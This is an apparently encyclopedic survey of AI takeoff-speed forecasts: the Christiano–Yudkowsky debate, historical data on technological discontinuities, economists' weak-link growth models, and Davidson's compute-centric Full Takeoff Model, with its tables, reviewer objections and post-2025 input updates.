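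In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, Christiano uses a simple model to show where the boundary between sudden and gradual takeoff lies. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. With human output set at 100, the total grew from 101 to 200 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes that past a doubling, so this path just qualifies as gradual.

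If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only a third as much as people do. Over the preceding four years, total output has grown by about a third plus any growth in human output, well short of the four-year doubling that a gradual takeoff requires. In this model, a takeoff is gradual if AI output grows less than about threefold a year.

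Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that, but expected several things to slow this growth. The most important is that people and AI produce more together than separately. For example, an AI that can handle only short tasks is more useful when a person plans the longer project. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly gradual. Another commenter thought people would add too little for this to matter.

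Christiano, the best-known gradualist, originally gave a 30% chance that the world would fail the test, and later raised this to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability is on scenarios that would only narrowly fail it. But Christiano's estimate for an abrupt leap, comparable to someone suddenly inventing teleportation, has fallen below 10%.

The LessWrong post itself argues that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. AI starts from a tiny share of the economy, so even steady exponential growth might barely affect world output until AI is about to transform it. Christiano replies that AI could easily add trillions of dollars of value before it becomes superintelligent, but says this is harder to imagine if transformative AI arrives in the 2020s rather than the 2030s. If world output began growing by 19% a year tomorrow, it would still not complete the four-year doubling until the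 end of 2030. The sooner very powerful AI arrives, therefore, the more likely the world is to fail the test, even if AI improves smoothly.

There may be a precedent for failing this test. Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory and looked for a doubling that was not preceded by one over an interval four times as long. The estimates show one around 9000 BC, when farming was beginning. Christiano doubts figures for such remote periods and expects later revisions to make the acceleration look more gradual.

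### A predecessor that nobody notices

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone will have invested heavily in the weaker predecessor. In the debate with Christiano, he imagines a company's board agreeing to spend $100 million on scaling up an AI because of an exciting result. A slightly worse AI had come earlier, but it produced no such result, so nobody scaled it up.

Yudkowsky relates this to the investor Peter Thiel's idea that technology has "secrets", facts that people could discover but that few know. Christiano's argument requires the path to powerful AI to have no such secrets, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before others had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from areas with too little investment for this to hold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small project compared with total spending on vehicles, and so was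 the first nuclear reactor compared with military research. The world might likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive prototype comes from a small project outside the main areas of investment.

Regulation might also keep a powerful prototype from earning much. A company could have the technology for a true self-driving car years before it had permission to sell one. Yudkowsky thinks small improvements fail in most of the economy, where only those clever enough to get around the rules succeed.

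Christiano replies that one new trick often transforms a single project but rarely the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. AlphaGo was a large advance partly because a big lab had entered a field of much smaller projects, and Christiano thinks even that advance amounted to only a few years of progress. New methods also tend to start worse than existing ones. In a big field, investors usually notice a promising method well before it overtakes its rivals, as they did with solar power and digital computers.

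Christiano points out that regulation is unlikely to stop every country from using AI to improve factories, robots, power lines and computer chips. If AI prototypes could go from useless to world-ending in one step, there should also be products that go from nothing to $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky's view allows for such products but does not predict them.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a field. If a small team made a sudden breakthrough, a gradualist could always say afterwards that few people had been working in the team's narrow specialty. Defenders of Christiano's view accept that narrow fields progress less smoothly, but argue that a technology able to rival the rest of the world's output has to be judged against a very large field.

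Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Christiano thinks this level of spending makes it hard, though still possible, for one developer to pull far ahead. Investors are unlikely to have overlooked a much better version of today's language models, though they could more easily have overlooked a different kind of AI, such as the brain-like method Byrnes expects. Christiano says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

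### How often technologies jump

Both sides in this debate rely on selected examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is a more systematic attempt to find out how often technological progress jumps. The group looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and asked the public for suggestions. It then collected historical data on related measures, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, which gave 38 trends in about 21 areas.

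AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, and only five had passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. It also judged whether each jump was a clear break, since a noisy trend can appear to jump by chance.

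| | All jumps | Large jumps | Clear breaks | Large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and clear jumps. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Almost a third of the trends contain such a jump, but this is an upper limit on how common the jumps are, since AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used looser criteria and counted "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

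*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year. Over a ten-year takeoff, that comes to about 1%, which can support the case for gradual progress. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. That share is substantial, and it is the more relevant figure if takeoff covers a fixed amount of progress rather than a fixed number of years.

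Discontinuities were also more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Those trends had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while all the others had 0.7. Builders can easily push one feature to an extreme if they neglect the others. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

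These findings suggest that the share of paid work AI can do should rise fairly smoothly, because it is closer to a measure of overall value than to a single feature. They give less reason to expect dangerous abilities to grow smoothly, since those can depend on a single feature. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed warfare because one aircraft could now destroy a city, regardless of the bomb's cost.

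Some of the jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner of 1909, but it could fly only a short distance. Aeroplanes kept getting faster over the next 16 years, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. They then broke it at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Yudkowsky expects smooth progress to have abrupt effects in this way. But Grace notes that people who follow the underlying trends can sometimes see such a jump coming, as they could have with intercontinental missiles.

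Grace also found that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, after ceramic superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the highest temperature at which any material could superconduct rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

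### Does the base rate apply to AI?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether AI is more likely than other technologies to progress discontinuously. It finds none of the arguments convincing but regards the question as open. It starts from an "extremely low" base rate, which reflects an early stage of the research, when AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities. Grace later concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

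AI Impacts disputes the argument that takeoff would be sudden because developers could make millions of copies of the first human-level AI at once. It replies that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying would therefore amplify a jump with another cause, but would not create one.

Another argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI needs many skills to replace a person, and by the time it has the last of them, it will be far better than people at the others. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road, for example, might be superhuman at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts responds that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them, and that uneven skills are common whenever one kind of process replaces another. If uneven skills often caused large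 jumps, history should contain more such jumps.

A third possibility is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, which researchers might find in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps in progress are rare. Strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps would change its mind.

The historical record is least informative about AI that improves itself, because none of the technologies in the study did research. AI Impacts argues that feedback loops are common but rarely become strong enough to dominate the world, though it says good quantitative models could change its view. The study also covers only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors. Neither contains a jump equal to more than ten years of progress, but two narrow skills are a small sample, and both trends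 end before modern language models.

### Weak links

The economists argue that even extraordinary AI would raise output slowly while people still have to do some essential tasks. This argument applies whether or not AI improves smoothly. The usual illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although its other parts were working. In the workshop with ten steps, a machine that does five of them a million times faster than a person only doubles output.

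Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this to computers in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He points out that the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though computers can do them almost instantly.

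Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti turned the idea into a model of the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's notes on a seminar about an earlier version of the work (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

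In the model, tasks are weak links, so a huge amount of one can't make up for too little of another. Software, for example, makes up about 2% of US output, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Growth accelerates later, as machines take over more of the other tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that a large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that, because of weak links, the dangers could arrive before the economic benefits. An AI that excels only at software might do little for the economy but could still help someone hack the financial system.

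The model's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier version in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that in the fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, enough to double output in less than six years. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than the model allows.

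The experience with computers is good evidence that a machine with limited skills won't transform the economy, however fast it becomes. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do all cognitive tasks, because that AI would remove most of the weak links that kept computers from having a larger effect. Physical work and scarce equipment would still hold growth back. The length of the economists' gradual phase therefore depends on the time AI takes to learn the remaining cognitive tasks, and that time is an assumption of the model, not something it derives.

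Weak links also make the end of the transition steeper. In the workshop, output rises by only 11% when the machine learns the first step but doubles when it learns the ninth. If AI took decades to learn the first eight steps and then learned the last two in a year, modest growth would suddenly become explosive. Christiano expects a smoother transition because he thinks AI will be a passable substitute for people before it is a perfect one, so no single remaining task will hold everything back.

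### Broad automation and slow organisations

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, take bottlenecks seriously but expect much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they find it plausible that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, though they think high confidence is unwarranted.

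Proponents of gradual progress differ from believers in an intelligence explosion over where growth would come from. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and law. On this view, AI researchers in a data centre can't transform the world by themselves. AI has to spread through many industries, each of which needs new equipment and experience, so the process takes longer even if growth eventually becomes explosive.

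In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic AI, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes and reorganise its staff. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

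This argument is strong for hospitals, governments and large firms, but weaker for AI companies, which can give a new model to their own researchers long before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous one. New businesses can also organise themselves around AI from the start. So slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI's benefits, but not necessarily the next generation of AI.

Yudkowsky, too, expects institutions to adopt AI slowly, but thinks that an AI will eventually be powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. Slow institutions would make the transition gradual only if AI continued to depend on them. Christiano accepts a version of this point. He thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were at first unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, and that changed one day.

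## Davidson's growth model: a wide gap crossed quickly

Davidson tries to calculate how quickly AI will learn the cognitive tasks that people still do, which economists such as Jones and Tonetti have to assume. His Full Takeoff Model combines an economic growth model with estimates of the effective compute needed to train AI for different shares of cognitive work. On his best guesses, developers cross the gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) in about five years. Progress in the model is continuous, and the crossing is fast because AI does more and more of the research that improves AI.

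Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can adjust the settings and see how the forecast changes.

### One turn of the loop

The simulation advances in small steps of time and repeats the same calculation at each step:

1. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess run, 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.
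3. If there are enough chips to run the necessary copies, AI takes over those tasks and people move to the others.
4. People, AI and equipment together produce goods and services, research on chips and research on AI software.
5. The research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better, and a larger economy has more money for training. Effective compute rises, and the next step starts from the higher level.

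*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each of the three activities in the fourth step its own production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs. In the model, population and the general level of technology follow paths fixed in advance, so AI speeds up research on AI and chips but does not invent better building methods or medicines.

The figure of 10³⁶ builds on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates training compute by comparing AI with the human brain and other biological systems. Its median estimate for AI that would transform the economy was 10³⁵. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds one order of magnitude because doing every cognitive task is probably harder than transforming the economy.

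Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year. Human effort in software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and the people and equipment in chip research grow by 17% instead of 4%. Developers also start using a much larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training runs. Davidson calls these investment assumptions "hacky" because the model leaves out companies' reasons for investing.

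### Ideas get harder to find

More research produces better technology, but each improvement takes more work than the last. Economists call growth models with this property semi-endogenous. If *R* is all the research effort made so far, the level of technology *A* follows the rule

*A* ∝ *R*ʳ

where *r* measures how well research pays off. Davidson fits it to historical data and gets about 1.25 for AI software and 5 for chips. Doubling the total research effort therefore doubles software efficiency one and a quarter times, and doubles FLOP per dollar five times.

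Suppose researchers have put in 100 units of effort so far. The rule gives the extra effort they need for each further doubling:

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency (*r* = 1.25) | 74 | 129 | 225 |
| FLOP per dollar (*r* = 5) | 15 | 17 | 20 |

A fixed number of software researchers would take three times as long to double efficiency the third time as the first. Research effort therefore has to grow exponentially to keep up a steady pace. The growth rate of technology is then *r* times the growth rate of total effort, so if software effort grows 25% a year, efficiency grows 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

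Chips respond much more strongly to research, but slowly. Total past spending is large compared with one year's budget, so when growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, growth in the total takes about eight years to pass 10%. Davidson therefore expects FLOP per dollar to double only every three years at first.

### Four orders of magnitude in eight years

Before adding any help from AI, Davidson works out how quickly human investment alone would cross the gap. He compares this to a world in which developers train ever better AI but use it only for demonstrations. After investors wake up, the ingredients of effective compute grow as follows:

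| Ingredient | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| Share of those chips used for the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a limit | 0.31 |
| FLOP per dollar | 23% at first | 0.10 |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |

These continuously compounded rates add up to about 0.64 OOMs a year, close to Davidson's rounded figure of 0.7. Once the largest training run can't take a larger share of the world's chips, growth slows to about 0.4 OOMs a year, even though chip research has begun to produce results by then.

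In the best-guess scenario, the growing share of chips supplies one of the four OOMs. The other ingredients supply the remaining three at 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes about eight years. The whole crossing therefore averages half an OOM a year.

The share of chips matters even more if the gap is narrow. With a gap of two OOMs, the share still supplies one, and the other ingredients need only two or three years to supply the second. Halving the gap to two OOMs therefore shortens takeoff by about two-thirds.

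### What partial automation adds

Suppose AI automates a share *x* of tasks, so people can concentrate on the rest. If AI only matches what people used to produce at each task, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*), as it did in the workshop with ten steps.

AI will soon do more than match people, because developers can run far more copies than there are workers. How much this helps depends on whether plenty of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Davidson describes this with a parameter *ρ*. With unlimited AI at the automated tasks, output rises by a factor of

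1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/*ρ*)

His best guess for *ρ* is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The true effect lies somewhere between the two limits:

| Share of tasks automated | AI matches human output per task | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 1.25 | × 1.95 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 8 |
| 75% | × 4 | × 64 |

The workshop is the extreme case, where *ρ* is minus infinity and the exponent is 1. At *ρ* = −1 the exponent is 2, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by at most four. Much of the acceleration in Davidson's model therefore comes from assuming that bottlenecks are moderate, and he describes the evidence for that assumption as only weakly relevant.

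Davidson uses the same formula for research. If AI automates half the tasks in software research, the amount of research done each year at least doubles. This gain multiplies with growth in human effort, so a team that has also doubled in size does at least four times as much. But the gain in speed fades if automation stops, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Research keeps accelerating only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

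Even with full automation, the supply of laboratories and of computing power for experiments still limits research in the model.

### From eight years to three

Without help from AI, crossing the gap takes 12 years in the full model, compared with eight in the simple calculation. The full model is slower because it includes further complications, such as the time new chip designs take to reach production and the fact that researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Automation makes the crossing about two and a half times as fast, reducing it to five years.

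| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI, best guesses | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

For the last row, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each setting at random from a plausible range, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. They redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research in the early 2020s. Combining a wide gap with a low requirement for full automation implies this, because it puts the 20% mark within easy reach of existing systems. Redrawing such cases lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and shortens takeoff to about four years. The simulations also allow for AI research being much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens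 takeoff by another year.

The median doubling times in the simulations, in years, show how late the acceleration comes:

| Time before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Software improves only slightly faster five years before the end than it did five years earlier, but a year before the end it doubles every ten weeks. Someone judging takeoff by the pace of AI research would have about two years of clear warning.

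The model probably makes economic growth too fast, because it has no delay between developing AI and using it. Without a correction for this, the takeoff would narrowly fail Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles within one. Interpolation between the model's figures gives growth of a little over 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

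### The range of forecasts

The simulations give a wide range of results, which Davidson then adjusted by judgement to account for what the model leaves out. All the figures are in years and are conditional on full automation by 2100.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI and chip research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
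| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI and chip research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* states similar views as probabilities. He gives about a 50% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years in the whole economy, but only 30% in AI research. For less than ten years, the chances are about 80% and 70%, respectively. Another version of the simulations, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has a median of 3.6 years, so the medians are only rough estimates.

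Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, but takeoff takes longer in research because it starts earlier, when progress is slower. For example, if AI can automate 20% of AI research in 2030 and all of it by mid-2034, takeoff in research lasts four and a half years. If it can automate 20% of the whole economy in 2032 and all of it in 2035, takeoff there lasts three. By 2032, AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI, so the economy's entire takeoff happens while progress is fast. Takeoff in research also includes the earlier years, when AI contributes little.

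The result depends most on how much effective compute full automation requires. In a second set of simulations, Davidson lowers the median requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹. Median takeoff falls from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moves from 2043 to 2033. A low requirement limits how wide the gap can be, because the gap has to fit between existing systems and full automation. AI also becomes useful while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can then increase that share quickly.

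The width of the gap is the next most important setting, followed by the amount of duplicated research and the returns to software research. Davidson tested each setting by changing it while holding the others at his best guesses, which can miss cases where two settings matter only in combination.

### Why a wider gap can bring full automation sooner

A wide gap makes takeoff longer. But if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also brings full automation sooner, because the 20% mark is lower and AI starts helping with research earlier.

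Suppose that the largest training run today uses 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute and full automation requires 10³⁶. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by one order of magnitude a year after that.

| Width of the gap | AI can do 20% of tasks | Full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | after 8 years | after 10 years | 2 years |
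| 4 OOMs | after 4 years | after 8 years | 4 years |

With the wider gap, takeoff is twice as long but ends two years earlier. In the Full Takeoff Model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years. These figures quantify the pattern seen in the debate over the term "slow takeoff".

The rule depends on what we hold fixed. If researchers discovered that the hardest tasks need more compute than they thought, while the 20% mark stayed where it was, the gap would widen and full automation would come later. The model treats its settings as independent, but the same facts may affect several of them. For example, evidence that companies struggle to fit AI into their work might suggest both a wider gap and tighter bottlenecks. Tighter bottlenecks would weaken AI's contribution to research, which could lead to a slower takeoff and a later arrival.

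Davidson concludes that full automation by 2060 is hard to avoid unless it requires a great deal of compute and the gap is narrow. If the gap is wide, much weaker AI could bring in enough money and research to reach full automation.

Davidson also thinks takeoff is unlikely to last for decades. That would require AI to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy and still be decades from full automation, even though full automation does not need an extreme amount of compute. He thinks the money and the automated research would close such a gap within about ten years. This assumes that AI is held back by a lack of money and research. If the tasks automated later depend on data that is slow to collect, investors might lose patience and cut their spending, and takeoff could be long even without an extreme compute requirement.

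### Where jumps come in

Capability rises smoothly in all of the simulations, but takeoff lasts less than a year in about 15% of them. These fast takeoffs mostly happen when the gap is narrow and there is plenty of room to use more of the world's chips, or when AI has already automated much of AI research by the start of takeoff.

Davidson accounts for discontinuous jumps outside the model. He finds the specific arguments for them unconvincing but tentatively gives a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human range. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because a jump could carry AI across even a wide gap. Smaller jumps could carry it across a moderate gap, which may be why he adds more than six points.

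He also lengthens takeoff in general by about 30%, because companies need time to start using AI in research, move people into new roles and gather training data. The range of his own forecast is therefore wider than that of the simulations at both ends, with almost the same median.

### Objections to the model

One reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* considers the work close to the best this kind of analysis can achieve, but compares it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. Many of the model's formulas could have the wrong form.

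One example is the assumption that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer cites experiments by Droppo and Elibol (2021) on two kinds of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer. The two perform equally well at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that level, an LSTM needs *n*^1.18 times that compute to match a transformer that uses *n* times that compute. At a hundred times that level, the LSTM needs about 2.3 times as much compute as the transformer. At a million times, it needs 12 times as much.

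An improvement measured on small systems may therefore be worth much more on large ones. The reviewer calculates that moving from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would multiply the transformer's advantage by about 150, and that three such inventions could lead forecasters to underestimate software progress by a factor of several million. AI would then cross the gap much faster than Davidson expects. The factor of 150 is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from one pair of architectures and the calculation extends it far beyond any training run. But the calculation shows that the simple product in the model could be badly wrong even if the underlying trends continue.

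The reviewer also thinks that a new algorithmic trick could lead to AI that can do all cognitive work within a few years. One precedent is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It seems more like a new way of using a model than a gain in efficiency, so effective compute may not capture it. Davidson's allowance for discontinuities covers such tricks only roughly. Chain of thought has since become standard in advanced AI models and has made them far more capable, but they still cannot do all cognitive work.

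If no such trick appears, the reviewer expects takeoff to be slower than in the model, because several of Davidson's arguments about the size of the gap give only a minimum. If one argument implies a gap of at least two OOMs and another implies at least four, the gap is at least four, so averaging them to get three would underestimate it.

Another criticism is that the code derives the thresholds below 20% from the width of the gap instead of taking them as separate inputs, which can produce strange results. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks require 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and nothing about the easier ones. With the 20% mark still at 10³², the compute that AI needs for 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, and investors start to increase spending rapidly about two and a half years sooner. A defender can say that if tasks are spread widely above the 20% mark, they are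 probably spread widely below it too. That is a plausible guess about an unknown distribution, but a poor reason to change the forecast for systems that already exist.

Delays between inventing something and using it are a further problem. Davidson partly allows for them through the one-year limit on adoption in his definition of "readily", which narrows the gap. The reviewer objects that narrowing the gap does not have the same effect as adding a delay. Growth can accelerate towards a vertical line only if the delay shrinks towards zero. Even a fixed delay of three months would prevent that, since AI could not double its research speed every ten weeks if each improvement took longer than that to come into use. Davidson replies that AI companies and chip makers face less regulation and customer resistance than most industries, so their delays should be short. This addresses delays in adoption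 better than delays from training runs, which can take months.

There is also disagreement over how much research effort is duplicated. At the model's usual setting, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some people repeat each other's work. Some critics expect much more duplication when rival companies and countries race in secret. At the most pessimistic setting they propose, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 7%, and full automation in the best-guess run moves from 2040 to 2045. However, a penalty that fits human researchers may be too severe for automated research, because an AI assistant that makes each researcher twice as fast adds no rival team, and copies of an AI system can share what they learn.

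The model also counts only tasks that people did in 2020. If automation creates new kinds of work for people, AI could master every task on the list without replacing all human cognitive labour. Users can allow for this by tightening bottlenecks and raising the requirement for full automation. But the right requirement then depends on which jobs exist by that time, and therefore on the timetable the model is supposed to predict.

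The reviewer objected that the framework did not let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving AI longer to think. Davidson improved the published version by including this trade-off. His best guesses imply that by the time developers can train AI for all cognitive tasks, they could run about ten trillion copies, so they would have computing power to spare. Using it for longer thinking could reduce the necessary training run by one to three OOMs and bring full automation forward by about five years.

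Finally, nobody had checked the model against events. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see whether it would have predicted the following decade, and looking for surprising predictions that people could test by about 2027.

### Inputs that events have overtaken

Within a few years of publication, several of the model's inputs proved much too low. With the original settings, effective compute in the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold (0.4 OOMs) a year before investors recognized AI's potential. By early 2025, the measured rate was about twelvefold (1.1 OOMs) a year, because training runs used four to five times as many operations each year and algorithms became about three times as efficient. At that rate, developers would cross a gap of four OOMs in under four years with no extra help from AI.

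Davidson had assumed that algorithms for the most general AI doubled in efficiency only every two and a half years. He called this conservative, since most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. A threefold gain each year means a doubling in less than eight months.

Investment also surged sooner than the model allowed. Davidson tied the surge to AI that could automate work worth about $3 trillion a year. But AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at around $20 billion a year in late 2025, when investment was already enormous. Investors are evidently willing to fund AI well before it can do the work they hope it will do.

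AI Futures Project reports that the newer data moves the model's median for full automation from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The faster growth in compute and algorithms accounts for about half of the change and, on its own, moves full automation to late 2034.

The rest comes from a lower estimate of what full automation requires. AI systems of late 2024 used around 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. If they could automate about 2.5% of AI research, the model puts the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Together, the two changes bring full automation to around 2030 and cut the time between 20% and 100% automation from about four years to two or three.

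The estimate of 2.5% is much less certain than the measurements of compute. Nobody can directly measure the share of research tasks that AI can readily automate, and plausible figures for late 2024 ranged from 1% to 10%. The calculation also relies on Davidson's guess that AI needs six OOMs to go from 1% of tasks to all of them. If it needs eight, full automation is much further away, even from the same starting point.

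Faster investment has a less certain effect on the length of takeoff than on its date. In 2023, Davidson estimated that developers could increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips by three to four OOMs, but that by 2030 they could increase it by only one or two more. Any of this increase that happens before AI reaches the 20% mark can't happen afterwards, and the share of chips was the fastest-growing input in his calculation.

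Growth in compute may also slow just as AI starts to cross the gap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030, and more slowly each year after that. If AI reaches the 20% mark around then, crossing the gap quickly will depend more on better algorithms, and therefore on how much AI speeds up software research.

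## Forecasting models built since 2025

In 2023 AI did too little research for anyone to measure its effect, so Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate what full automation would require. Forecasters now have years of benchmark results, sales figures and reports from inside AI companies. Most extrapolate one trend in this data to a milestone, such as AI that can take over all of a company's programming. They also focus on research at a single leading AI company, whereas Davidson simulated the whole economy.

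### Investment as a decision

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the later model closest to Davidson's. In GATE, investment in AI buys effective compute, which automates tasks. According to AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of the newer models, GATE keeps Davidson's gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, and uses comparisons with the brain to set the upper end.

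GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in treating investment as a decision made within the simulated economy. In Davidson's model, spending surges by a fixed rule once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. In GATE, spending on chips and training leaves less money for other things now but raises output later, so it can make sense to spend heavily before AI earns much. Real investors had done this by 2025. GATE also tracks the compute for training AI separately from the compute for running it, and uses both to calculate how many tasks AI can automate and how much AI labour is available for each.

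With its median settings, GATE predicts that AI will first be able to do almost everything in 2034. This is six years earlier than the date from Davidson's model with its original settings. But Epoch AI doesn't claim that GATE accurately describes what happens after AI has automated AI research, which may be the fastest part of takeoff.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later.

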